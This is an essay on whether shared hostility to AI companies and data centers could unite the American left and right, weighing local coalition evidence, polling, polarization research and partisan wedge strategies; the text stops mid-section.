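# A shared corporate villain: does a common industry enemy unite left and right, and would it do so against AI companies?

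## What a shared corporate villain is, and four things "depolarizing" can mean

A shared corporate villain is a company or industry that people on opposite sides of politics blame for the same harm. American campaigners have cast Purdue Pharma (the maker of the painkiller OxyContin), the alcohol industry and the Big Tech platforms in this role. AI companies could be next, and one argument for casting them is that a common enemy might make the politics of AI less partisan.

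A recent dispute in Kentucky is an example of such agreement. In late July 2026, around 200 people came to a planning hearing in Harrodsburg to oppose a large data center, a warehouse of the kind of computers that run AI services. Their county, Mercer, gave Donald Trump 74% of its vote in 2024. One speaker, a Vietnam veteran named Dallas Waterfield, brought up Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the left-wing Democratic congresswoman, who had held up jars of dirty well water from near a Meta data center in Georgia. According to WKMS's *Hyperscale data centers provoke bipartisan outrage across Kentucky* (2026), Waterfield considers her a "communist" and disagrees with her on almost everything, but he agreed with her on this issue. He offered to go to Georgia, bring back some of the water and invite an official to drink it.

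So a conservative and a socialist want the same thing, but he still calls her a communist. Whether that counts as depolarization depends on what the word means.

### The villain frame

A villain frame presents a problem as deliberately caused by a particular company or industry. Requiring intent makes this narrower than the usual academic notion. In *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022) treat political arguments as stories with victims, heroes and villains, where the villain is simply whoever is responsible for the harm. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* sets out the political scientist Deborah Stone's four kinds of causal story (accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent). A villain frame is an intentional story, the kind that blames someone who knowingly did harm. The chapter's examples of this kind are businesses: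 firms that preferred profit to pollution control, and cigarette makers.

People angry about data centers often blame something other than a corporate villain. In Mercer County, one resident spoke of "the greed of a few", which comes close to a villain frame, but another shouted "sell out!" at the planning commissioners, blaming local government. Trump, who promotes data centers, suggested that China was behind the local opposition. Some people object to the technology itself. Tavernise talked to residents of seven Michigan towns for *Opposition to Data Centers*, a May 2026 New York Times story, and their reasons included fear of AI, electricity prices and home values.

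These targets lead to different politics. Anger at officials falls on whichever party governs, which in Michigan means the Democrats, who gave data centers tax breaks. People can fear a technology without blaming the companies that make it. Suspicion of China helps the companies, because they can present themselves as racing China on the country's behalf. In practice, people combine these targets. Tavernise writes that a conservative hunter and a left-leaning musician who campaign together have "common enemies" in powerful tech companies, the Michigan Democrats and Trump. A poll that finds opposition to data centers is therefore weak evidence of whom the respondents hold responsible.

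Technology companies have well-known bosses, which helps them fit the role of shared villain. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch says in Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, whereas the tech executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people".

### Four outcomes

Saying that a shared villain "depolarizes" an issue can mean any of four things: partisans dislike each other less, the parties' voters agree more on the issue, politicians of both parties pass a law together, or the industry stays unattached to either party. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these for proof of another.

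Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, separate from their disagreements about policy. The standard measure is the "feeling thermometer". Survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the score for the other party from the score for the respondent's own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference in the main American election survey rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. Nearly all the rise came from colder feelings toward the other party.

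Because this measure is the difference between how people rate their own party and the other party, it also falls when they come to like their own party less. Iyengar and colleagues attribute a small drop between 2012 and 2016 to this. Steve Marshall, a conservative opponent of the Mercer County project, told WKMS that both parties had sold out to a "corporatocracy". If an anti-corporate campaign leads many people to share Marshall's view, measured affective polarization will fall even if nobody likes the other party more than before.

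The party gap is the difference between the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who hold an opinion. On local AI data centers, the gap is small by American standards. Teirstein and Yoder cite a Gallup poll in which 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed such centers, a gap of 12 points.

The gap can have little to do with affective polarization. Suppose, for example, that a campaign against a company persuades many Republicans and changes nothing else.

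| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who want strict limits on the company | 40% | 70% |
| Democrats who want strict limits on the company | 70% | 70% |
| Party gap | 30 points | 0 points |
| Average rating of one's own party (both sides) | 75 | 75 |
| Average rating of the other party (both sides) | 25 | 25 |
| Affective polarization | 50 degrees | 50 degrees |

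The campaign has closed the gap completely, but the two sides dislike each other just as much as before. Every Republican who changed his mind could be a Waterfield. Agreement could also warm feelings, but that would be a separate effect and needs separate evidence. Iyengar and colleagues note that affective polarization sometimes grows even while disagreement on policy shrinks. Mason (2015) argues in *I Disrespectfully Agree* that partisan bias and anger can rise without an equal rise in disagreement on the issues, because identity drives them.

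Feelings did change in some cases. In Mason, Michigan, a Trump voter named Paula Caltrider had blocked Rita Leolani Vogel, who opposes Trump, on Facebook. The two then teamed up against a data center ordinance, and Vogel told Tavernise that they laugh about it now. Their story may reflect a real effect, since people who work together on a campaign have more reason to revise their opinion of each other than people who merely hold the same view. But Caltrider warmed to one woman she had come to know, while the thermometer measures feelings toward a party, most of whose supporters she will never meet.

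People who want new rules care most about getting a law passed. A cross-party coalition is a set of politicians, groups or voters from both parties who act together on one issue, and affection between its members is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to succeed. Marketplace's *Data center opposition is forging unlikely bipartisan alliances in Alabama* (2026) describes how Thatcher Rotenberry, who works for a Democratic congressional campaign, and Rachael Schaffer, who calls herself pretty conservative, are fighting data centers together in Brookwood, Alabama. The city rezoned the land anyway and then passed a $314.5 million tax break for data center construction. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that where Nebraska farmers and the state Sierra Club worked together, the county approved a 12-month moratorium. A pause is about the easiest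 thing for such allies to agree on, since it leaves the permanent rules for later. Rotenberry says of his conservative neighbors, "We just see a different legislative fix", but a coalition that wants a lasting law has to agree on one.

The last outcome is that the industry stays tied to neither party. This lasts as long as it has friends and critics in both, so that a voter cannot guess a politician's view of it from the politician's party. Data centers fit fairly well in 2026. Trump champions them, while the Republican governor of Texas has halted approvals. In Loudoun County, Virginia, one Democratic supervisor is trying to unseat another over data centers, as NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) reports. But politicians from both parties can attack an industry and still tie it to one of them. Weissert and Montoya Bryan compare two campaign messages against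 data centers. Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, says "we are not for sale". Chuck Gray, a Republican running for Congress in Wyoming, says that Silicon Valley can build its "liberal empire" elsewhere, which presents the industry as an arm of the Democratic Party.

An industry that is tied to neither party isn't necessarily weak, because both parties may protect it. This is roughly what Marshall was complaining about.

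### The two wings that would have to agree

Most hopes for a coalition against corporations rest on two groups, the populist right and the progressive left. The populist right is made up of conservatives who side with ordinary people against elites, including large corporations. Much of Trump's MAGA movement belongs to it. The progressive left is made up of Democrats and their allies who want strong limits on corporate power.

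The best evidence that the left and right wings share a grievance comes from a 2021 survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which sorted Americans into groups by their political values. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that 11% of the public were "Populist Right" and 6% were "Progressive Left". According to Pew Research Center's *Populist Right*, 82% of that group said that large corporations were having a negative effect on the country, and 87% said that the economic system unfairly favors powerful interests. Only the Progressive Left was more critical of corporations.

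Their complaints about corporations differed somewhat, however. For the Populist Right, corporations were one of many institutions that had gone wrong. Most also had a negative view of technology companies, labor unions, the entertainment industry and colleges, and 77% thought government was doing too many things better left to businesses and individuals. Progressives object on more purely economic grounds, to concentrated wealth and an unfair system, and they look to government to fix these problems.

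Pew's newest survey is less encouraging for a coalition. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,357 adults in November 2025 and divided them into nine new groups, which no longer include a Populist Right. Among the Leftward Progressives, a group on the left that makes up 7% of adults (the size is from TribLive), 92% call the economic system unfair and 82% say billion-dollar fortunes are bad for the country (Pew Research Center, *Leftward Progressives*, 2026). Among the strongest Trump supporters, the "No Apologies Right", the shares are 16% and 4%. About eight in ten of these Trump supporters also believe that government regulation of business does more harm than good (Pew Research Center, *No Apologies Right*, 2026). Yet many of them would have counted as Populist Right five years earlier, according to Straight Arrow's *Not red or blue*.

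Pew redrew the groups and asked a different question about the economy, and Republicans may find the system fairer when a Republican is president, so this does not show that right-wing populism has collapsed. Still, the right-leaning groups in which most people call the economy unfair make up just over a third of the right, and they are the least attached to Trump. Kiley and colleagues conclude that economic conservatism is what the groups on the right have in common. A Republican who loathes a particular company may well still dislike the regulation that would restrain it.

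### The question about AI companies

In American politics, party cues and wedge issues affect what happens after a campaign names a villain. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters which side of an issue is theirs. *The Nature of Affective Polarization* (Dias and Lelkes, 2022) argues that once the parties' positions are well known, a person's opinion on the issue also works as a badge of party membership. The pandemic is the standard warning. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) gives masks and vaccination as examples of ordinary choices that split the country once people associated them with a party. Wedge issues are a related danger. A party uses them to draw voters away from its rival, so it has little interest in settling them with the other party.

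Industries can also defend themselves by funding super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. They can also try to change who makes the rules by seeking federal preemption, a national rule that stops states from enforcing their own laws on a subject. Trump opposes state regulation of AI, so a coalition that wins in a statehouse may have to win again in Washington.

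The frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general models. Campaigners who name them as the enemy could build a lasting coalition, or they could tie the industry to one party and its critics to the other. The data center fights are only a rough guide, because residents there are often fighting developers that build no AI models, such as Panattoni in Mercer County, and much of the anger is about water and noise.

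One view is that a common corporate enemy can bring political opponents together and perhaps replace the old divide between them with a new one. Evan Sutton, a consultant who helps data center opponents find each other, told Teirstein and Yoder that he sees a chance to "build new cross-partisan alliances". Another view is that opposing the villain becomes one party's cause. Megan Mullin, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, told them that partisanship tends to overwhelm everything else once an issue attracts broad political attention. A more modest view, between these two, is that left and right can agree on the culprit long enough to win particular laws while still disliking each other and quarreling over the remedy.

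## The case that a common corporate enemy brings opponents together

Some people who hope a corporate enemy will unite left and right expect it to build trust, because people who fight the same company get to know each other and stop thinking so badly of the other side. Others expect voters to care more about a new conflict, between the public and a few rich owners, than about the old one between Democrats and Republicans. That could happen even if the two sides still disliked each other.

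### Trust between people who fight the same company

According to the argument from trust, opponents start working together because they need each other. A homeowner who wants to stop a project at next week's hearing has to fill the room, and would be foolish to turn away a neighbor for being a Democrat. As the two work together, each learns things about the other that have nothing to do with party, such as whether she keeps her word or has read the zoning documents. The homeowner comes to think of the neighbor mainly as the woman who got the water records, and her party becomes secondary.

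Ben Inskeep, program director of the Indiana consumer and environmental group Citizens Action Coalition, describes something like this in *The datacenter backlash is bringing the entire political spectrum together*, a Guardian essay from late August 2026. He describes the attitude of the residents he meets as "I might be a Maga Republican and you might be a liberal yahoo", but anyone who comes to help fight the data center is "my best friend". He says people come to most issues with a partisan view already formed, but there are no firm camps on data centers yet. So on his account, the trust depends partly on the issue being new.

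Supporters on the left also argue that the fight against data centers is unusually well suited to bringing strangers together. Common Dreams' *Why the Anti-Data Center Movement Is Succeeding Where Others Have Struggled* contrasts it with climate change, which is slow and varies from place to place; campaigns for racial justice, which have to win over people who have never experienced what the campaigners describe; and the Palestinian cause, which relies mostly on empathy. A data center is a building that everyone in town can see, and its noise and effect on electricity bills reach residents whatever their politics. In Monterey Park, outside Los Angeles, residents organized for months against an investment firm's project until the city council banned data center construction.

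This explains well why the local fights work, but it is less encouraging for a campaign against the frontier AI companies, because the features that Common Dreams credits are those of a warehouse. When a company trains a model in one state and sells it everywhere, people have no hearing to attend together, and the company affects a programmer, a retired farmer and a teenager in quite different ways.

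Some local disputes do involve a frontier AI company. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. Boston 25 News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* reports that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has challenged the state's approval of wells for the project. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a Republican candidate for county commission and a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, says that farmers and ranchers also fear for their water. Environmentalists and farmers therefore have a reason to cooperate, though they could also object to the wells separately.

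The same caution applies to news reports of political opponents protesting together. At a New Jersey protest against CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, The New Republic described a man whose T-shirt showed a crucifix, another shirt that said "Faith, Family, Freedom", and a protester in one that said "Free Palestine". Their willingness to protest together matters, but their shirts don't show what they think of each other. Experiments on common enemies, described in a later section, are a better test of whether feelings change.

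### Moving the line of conflict

The other version of the case rests on an academic theory. Political scientists Jennifer McCoy of Georgia State University and Murat Somer of Koç University in Istanbul study countries where elected leaders split society into two distrustful camps and weaken democracy in the process. They call this pernicious polarization, and it reinforces itself. Once voters see the other camp as a threat to their way of life, they will forgive their own leaders for breaking democratic rules, because losing looks worse. A politician gains little by toning down her rhetoric if her opponent doesn't do the same, and her own supporters may think she is a coward.

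McCoy, Somer and their colleague Russell Luke distinguish four strategies for an opposition. They are easiest to compare when used against the same opponent, an imaginary president who wins elections by telling rural voters that they are patriots and that people in the capital are disloyal and despise them.

- In reciprocal polarizing, the opposition answers in kind and calls the president's rural voters ignorant and dangerous. This confirms what he has been telling them.
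- In passive depolarizing, the opposition stays out of the quarrel, talks about roads and schools, and waits for tempers to cool. The president goes on deciding what politics is about.
- In active depolarizing, the opposition goes to the countryside, treats the president's voters with respect and campaigns openly for unity. Turkey's main opposition party did this in the 2019 race for mayor of Istanbul, which it won with a campaign handbook called the "Book of Radical Love".
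- In transformative repolarizing, the opposition starts a different fight, one in which most of the countryside and most of the capital are on the same side, and tries to make it the main fight in politics.

McCoy and Somer consider active depolarizing and transformative repolarizing more promising than the other two strategies. They think little of keeping quiet, but they do recommend reaching out to the other side, which succeeded in Istanbul. Enthusiasts sometimes go further and claim that calls for calm fail and only a new conflict works. The more careful claim is that appeals to unity may be too weak on their own if people have real grievances and nobody offers to do anything about them. A new conflict then has an advantage over a plea for civility, because it gives angry people something to be angry about together.

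McCoy, Somer and Luke base their ranking on reasoning about incentives, illustrated with cases from around the world, so it isn't a measured effect. McCoy and Somer are also writing about conflict over democracy, and they advise oppositions to repolarize "around democracy-building agendas". Applying their idea to a conflict with a handful of corporations extends it. That may be fair if concentrated wealth threatens democracy, but evidence that voters rallied against an autocrat doesn't show that they would rally against a software company.

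### How often countries depolarize, and for how long

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank where McCoy is a nonresident scholar, has published a comparative study of countries that escaped pernicious polarization. The study uses ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts, typically five to seven per country, how deeply society is divided into hostile camps and whether the camps' differences spill over into ordinary social relations. Ratings run from 0 (supporters of opposing camps are generally friendly) to 4 (generally hostile), and the study treats 3 or more as pernicious. A country depolarized if its score fell below 3, by at least 0.4, for at least five years.

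Between 1900 and 2020, countries came down from pernicious levels of polarization 105 times, in roughly half of all episodes, but the improvement often didn't last. It held for ten years or more in just under half of the 105 cases. In 15%, the country returned to pernicious levels within a decade, and the rest stayed close to those levels or drifted back toward them. Nearly half of the countries that kept polarization down, or at least under control, for a decade relapsed later. Only 14% of the cases led to low polarization over the long term, and only eleven democracies achieved it.

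The circumstances are more discouraging than the durations. Almost three quarters of the cases followed a foreign intervention, a struggle for independence, a violent conflict or a change of regime. The rest did not, but some of those were in autocracies, where a government can reduce open hostility by silencing one side. None occurred in a full liberal democracy, mainly because liberal democracies almost never get that polarized. The United States has been above the threshold since 2015 and is the only rich Western democracy to have stayed there.

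Defenders of a common enemy can use these results. If countries rarely depolarize on their own, and Americans don't want to wait for a war, then the shock has to come from politics, and a large new political conflict could provide it. This is a reasonable inference, but the study doesn't support it directly. It describes the circumstances in which polarization fell, makes no claim about causes, and doesn't count how many countries depolarized by shifting their main political divide. It does give reason to doubt that anger at AI companies would end American polarization for good, since lasting depolarization was rare even after wars and changes of regime.

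### The Guardian essay

The August essay in The Guardian explicitly applies transformative repolarization to data centers. It argues that rich interests have long used partisan anger to keep ordinary Americans divided, and that the data center fights may be the best chance in generations to turn this anger on the billionaires instead. On this view, the owners are to blame for the division as well as for the noise and the bills. This is much more ambitious than a claim about local allies, because it attributes part of the conflict between left and right to the people who benefit from it.

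The essay's most useful part is its testimony from organizers. Bryce Gustafson, a colleague of Inskeep's, has knocked on doors in Indiana for over a decade and usually finds at least a few people on the other side of any issue. But at a festival in Monrovia, a town of 1,600 where Google proposed a 550-acre data center, none of the 50 people he talked to wanted it. At least half a dozen came up to tell him they had voted for Trump and couldn't understand why Trump supported such projects. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement who won a Democratic congressional nomination in Michigan, says people can watch football together but seldom gather in settings where they also talk about politics.

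An organizer in Texas, who asked to remain anonymous, gives the closest description of the theory in action. He says rural Texans contact their state legislators about a data center and discover that these people are "batting for the tech oligarchs". They then conclude that the divide between left and right matters less than the one between the working class and big corporate interests. In his account, they change their minds after finding their own representatives on the wrong side. A woman in Hood County, Texas, which is 80% Republican, seems to have reached this point. When an interviewer for the news channel MS NOW asked whether she would let Democrats take the Senate if that was what it took to kill data centers, she said, "Yep. My entire community's going to break rank."

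The organizers' accounts may overstate the agreement, because organizers mostly hear from people who want to talk to them and have every reason to sound hopeful. The woman in Hood County was answering a leading question about what she would do, and the November elections will be a better guide to what her neighbors do. But at least one poll fits the organizers' account. According to Spotlight PA (2026), 53% of conservative Republicans oppose data centers in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. In the usual dispute between left and right, moderates would be more opposed than conservatives because they normally stand closer to the Democrats. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart like it.

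The essay is about a struggle that rises above party, yet its author wonders whether Democrats will seize the opportunity or let Republicans regain the initiative. McCoy and Somer would probably not object, since they write for oppositions that have to win elections, but a Republican reader may reasonably feel that someone is recruiting him.

Opposing data centers also differs from opposing the companies behind them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, applaud people for coming together but worry that the focus on buildings obscures a greater danger, the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies. The organizer and writer Astra Taylor sees the buildings as a way to get at the companies. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she describes an "industry chokepoint" that local campaigns can use to force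 a debate about who governs the technology. Her argument about leverage makes sense, since AI firms can't expand without land, water and power. But the people at a local hearing may not want that larger debate; a family worried about its well, for example, may be satisfied once the developer picks another county.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, speakers at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington criticized AI companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, organized the day-long event, which drew nearly 300 people. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, spoke immediately before Steve Bannon, the MAGA strategist who once advised Trump in the White House. Religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

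Sanders and Bannon criticized the AI companies in similar terms. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders said that tech leaders who want profits are making the decisions about AI, and that society shouldn't let them keep improving their products if they admit they are losing control. Bannon said that these leaders have money and power but not the public's trust, and that "their arrogance is overwhelming". Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, adds that Sanders challenged AI chief executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who want serious guardrails. Bannon promised that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

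"Oligarchs" has become a shared word for the enemy. Faiz Shakir, who managed Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, used it when he told Flanders (2026) about a "fleecing of America" through data centers. Donald Kendal, a conservative at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, uses it too. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, he recalls fighting Sanders over health care and the Green New Deal, then reading a Sanders article on AI that he felt he could have written. Kendal concludes that AI is neither a left nor a right issue and that what matters is who will hold power, which is nearly the same line of conflict that the Guardian's essayist draws.

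But Kendal, who spent years fighting what he calls Big Tech censorship, wants protection from government as much as from corporations. He is reluctant to ask for new regulations and suspects that he and Sanders would quickly disagree about solutions. Kendal might see an agency with strong powers over AI companies as another oligarchy, while Sanders might see it as the public's defense against the oligarchs.

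Sanders and Bannon were at least as far apart. Sanders announced a bill with the Texas Democrat Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligent AI permanently, and he wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and remove all Chinese nationals from the AI laboratories. These positions aren't strictly incompatible, since Washington signed arms treaties with Moscow during the Cold War while restricting what Moscow could buy. But Sanders treated China as a potential partner in restraint, while Bannon treated it as a thief. NPR saw little sign that the two men agreed on how to regulate AI.

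The day before the event, Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Bannon demanded restrictions on stage anyway, so at least one prominent figure on the populist right was willing to ignore a clear party cue. The two sides showed no sign of warming to each other, however. On the same stage, Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing".

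### A new dividing line is still a division

An obvious objection is that none of this is depolarization. If the trouble with American politics is that people sort each other into "us" and "them", finding a new "them" continues the habit. Even sympathetic observers such as NPR describe the data center debate in terms of division, calling it a "fault line" that cuts across the parties.

Supporters of transformative repolarization accept that they are proposing a division, but argue that some divisions are much healthier than others. The present one splits the country into two camps of similar size. Mother Jones' *The single most toxic issue in the midterms* (2026) notes that Democrats and Republicans dislike each other in almost the same proportions, while its correspondent Tim Murphy puts opposition to data centers at about three to one. When the camps are equal, every election might hand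 power to people whom half the country fears, but far fewer people have to fear the result when a large majority faces a few companies.

The majority also includes many people from both parties. In the Gallup figures that Teirstein and Yoder cite, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans oppose local AI data centers. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, that would make 138 opponents, 46% of them Republicans. A Democrat in this majority can't treat Republicans as the enemy without insulting nearly half of her own side. Polarization becomes pernicious when the same two groups oppose each other on every issue, so an issue that divides people differently works against it, even if the old conflict continues.

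What people are fighting about also matters. The Carnegie study identifies old disputes over citizenship and national identity as especially divisive, because people are often born on one side of them. A conflict over what a company may build, or who pays for its electricity, leaves more room for compromise, and an executive can stop being the enemy by changing what the company does.

This reply is persuasive as long as the majority stays a majority, but the history of populism gives some reason to doubt that it will. Somebody has to lead the public against the few, and people who agree about the few may disagree bitterly about the leader. Hugo Chávez governed Venezuela for fourteen years as the champion of the people against an oligarchy. In theory that set a very large group against a very small one, but Venezuelans divided over Chávez himself, and V-Dem's experts still rated the country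 perniciously polarized in 2020.

The group cast as villains can also grow. Bannon's enemies at the Assembly included Chinese researchers as well as American executives. The Blaze's *The data center backlash is getting spiritual* warns that Americans of all political views have begun to call both technology and the people who build it evil, although many of those people sincerely believe they are doing good. Casting opponents as villains encourages this because a villain must have intended harm. The healthier conflict that McCoy and Somer's followers hope for needs opponents who can lose an argument over electricity rates and go on living in the same country, which is easier when people see their opponent as a company rather than as evil.

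## The case that the villain ends up belonging to one party

On the opposing view, left and right agree about a corporate enemy for a while, but the company under attack seeks protection from politicians. Once one party provides it, the other has a new reason to attack the company, and the agreement ends, often before it has produced a law.

### From attack to partisanship

The sequence starts with an industry that voters of both parties dislike. Its executives can't easily become popular, but they have money and need only enough politicians to stop a bill. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a determined minority. Suppose 35 Democrats and 30 Republicans support a bill that sets strict rules for the industry. Its lobbyists can kill the bill by persuading six of them to oppose it. They will start with senators who already think regulation does more harm than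 good, and will do better still if they win over the leader of those senators' party, who can bring several senators at once.

The party that helps the industry gains campaign money. Its leaders also have a reason to defend the industry in public, because they have to explain their votes. They may say that the companies create jobs or that the country has to beat China. The other party then starts attacking the industry and its protectors together.

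Voters are the last to take their party's side, and few of them start with a firm opinion on how a company should test an AI model before releasing it. A Republican has two reasons to change his mind about the companies: his own leaders praise them, and the criticism he hears comes mostly from Democrats who want his vote. Once enough voters have changed their minds, the companies can expect little from the party that attacks them, and they donate more to the other one.

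People who expect the villain to end up belonging to one party usually have climate change in mind. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay addressed to people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, argues that industries facing carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades and billions making the issue look left-wing. This was easier because the left already liked the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists then took up many other causes, and Republicans who might have listened concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium that hostile actors will actively try to push you out of".

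The essay asserts this history without documenting it, and one reader replied that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favor climate action. The essay's own example also complicates the case for blaming villain frames, because the climate campaign it describes appealed to everybody's children and to polar bears. If the issue became partisan anyway, the threat to profits may have been enough to cause that, in which case gentler language about the companies wouldn't have helped much.

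### How far this has gone with AI

Some of these steps have already happened. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about the politics of AI, told the newsletter Faster, Please! in 2025 that the technology industry's alignment with the right was strong for now and often "born from backlash and frustration". In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) describes the order as part of Trump's effort to please tech moguls at the expense of his populist credentials.

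However, anger at AI companies can't have been what first drew tech executives to Trump. Some of them donated to his 2024 campaign, when AI was barely an election issue. The present backlash is at most a reason for them to keep supporting him.

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that large technology firms and populist leaders have a common interest in weak oversight. Regulatory agencies, independent courts and international bodies slow down both a leader who wants to act decisively and a company that wants to expand or use people's data. This explains how a movement that rails against elites can end up protecting some of the richest. The argument applies more to populists who run a government than to those who don't. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, has proposed regulations for AI, and a stronger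 regulator would not constrain him as it would a president.

Republican voters and legislators haven't followed Trump so far. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, and polls still find that majorities in both parties want more regulation. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies as saying that the interests of Trump's main AI adviser were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

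The Democrats are not a party against AI either. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up an AI commission in December 2025 and appointed Josh Gottheimer, who owns more than $40 million in Microsoft stock. According to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), the party still had no stated vision for the technology in August 2026. Legislators also continue to work across party lines. Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on bills against the misuse of personal data by AI surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

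But some Democrats have begun to give partisan cues from their side. In November 2025, when Republicans tried again to stop state AI laws, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to his Democratic colleagues (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He recalled the 99–1 vote of a few months earlier, in which nearly every Republican senator had voted with him, and then argued that Senate Democrats should "stand united" because Trump had sided with Big Tech.

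In an interview that his office reposted, Representative Ted Lieu of California said that many companies had "bent the knee to a corrupt president" and should answer for it at congressional hearings. He was speaking of big American companies in general, but AI companies could easily face the same complaint. A Republican parent can agree that a chatbot harmed children but is much less likely to agree that the company's offense was helping Trump.

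### Democrats who want a wedge issue

Several writers and strategists on the left would welcome a partisan fight over AI. In *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, Heer (2025) says openly that Democrats should use the backlash for "wedge politics". Trump champions AI, but working-class voters who supported him are wary of it, so Democrats can campaign on the difference.

Heer points to the elections of November 2025. Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, which data centers had helped push up. In Virginia, John McAuliff won a Republican seat in the House of Delegates with a campaign almost entirely about his opponent and the "unchecked growth" of data centers. In Georgia, two Democrats who criticized "sweetheart deals" for Big Tech won 60% of the vote against Republican members of the state's utility commission.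 These results suggest that the message didn't hurt Democrats. They are weaker evidence that it won votes, because Democrats did well overall that month and people resent high electricity bills regardless of who caused them.

In a New York Times essay that AlterNet summarized, Rob Flaherty, the deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, imagines a coalition of unemployed young software engineers in Tucson and underemployed autoworkers in Detroit. He wants Democrats to campaign in 2028 against Big Tech's excesses "and a Republican Party that has enabled them". He thinks they should "monopolize" the issue, or they may lose voters they take for granted.

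Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's labor secretary, begins a September 2026 essay for Common Dreams with Sanders and Bannon attacking the same oligarchs at the Pro-Human Assembly. By the end he asks whether Democrats will "seize the moment". He thinks Trump has made that easier, because voters now associate rich corporations with Republicans. In a Times-Siena poll he cites, 43% of likely voters said "elitist" describes Republicans, and 33% said it describes Democrats. He sees this as a partial return to the 1930s, when Franklin Roosevelt campaigned against "organized money".

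Others also argue that one party can benefit from anger that both sides share. The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats* notes that majorities of both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and concludes that Trump's deregulation "leaves the field open for Democrats". In a January 2026 letter to Jeffries, the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group, called AI regulation a cause with "rare support across party lines" and urged Democrats to break with Trump over it. Sanders and Schneier also call AI an emerging wedge issue, but they invite candidates of either party to take it up.

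But a wedge issue only works while the other party stays on the wrong side of it. If Republicans in Congress passed a strict AI law tomorrow, Democrats would get the rules they say they want but lose a campaign issue. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks this affects what politicians do. Writing in early 2026, he expected Democrats in Congress to delay legislation before the midterms, because they could probably get any law on better terms in the next Congress and could keep campaigning against Republicans in the meantime. He predicted a short opening for legislation after the election, which would close around late 2027 as the presidential primaries approached.

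Leicht doesn't expect either party to be united on AI, though. He foresees Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, attacking Vice President JD Vance in the primaries over the administration's record, while left-wing Democrats attack moderates such as Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who has industry donors. If AI divides both parties, its critics may find allies in each, although he thinks the infighting would make a law harder to pass.

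Wedge supporters and pessimists also disagree about what voters do when their party and their opinion conflict. A Republican who distrusts AI companies can adopt his party's view or vote for someone else. The pessimists expect most people to keep the party and change the opinion. Flaherty and Heer are betting that enough people will keep the opinion and change their vote, as the woman in Hood County, Texas, said her neighbors would over data centers.

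Even if the wedge works, one party may have to govern alone. A party with a large majority can still pass strong laws, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and a later Republican majority would have little reason to keep rules that Democrats had used against it.

### People who want both parties to stay open to rules

Many people who work on AI policy fear the outcome Flaherty wants. They expect to need laws whichever party is in power, and they will probably need to revise them as the technology changes. Leicht told Faster, Please! that after a serious AI accident or large job losses, Democrats could easily blame the administration's closeness to tech. If this message won elections, he expected policy to swing toward heavy restrictions.

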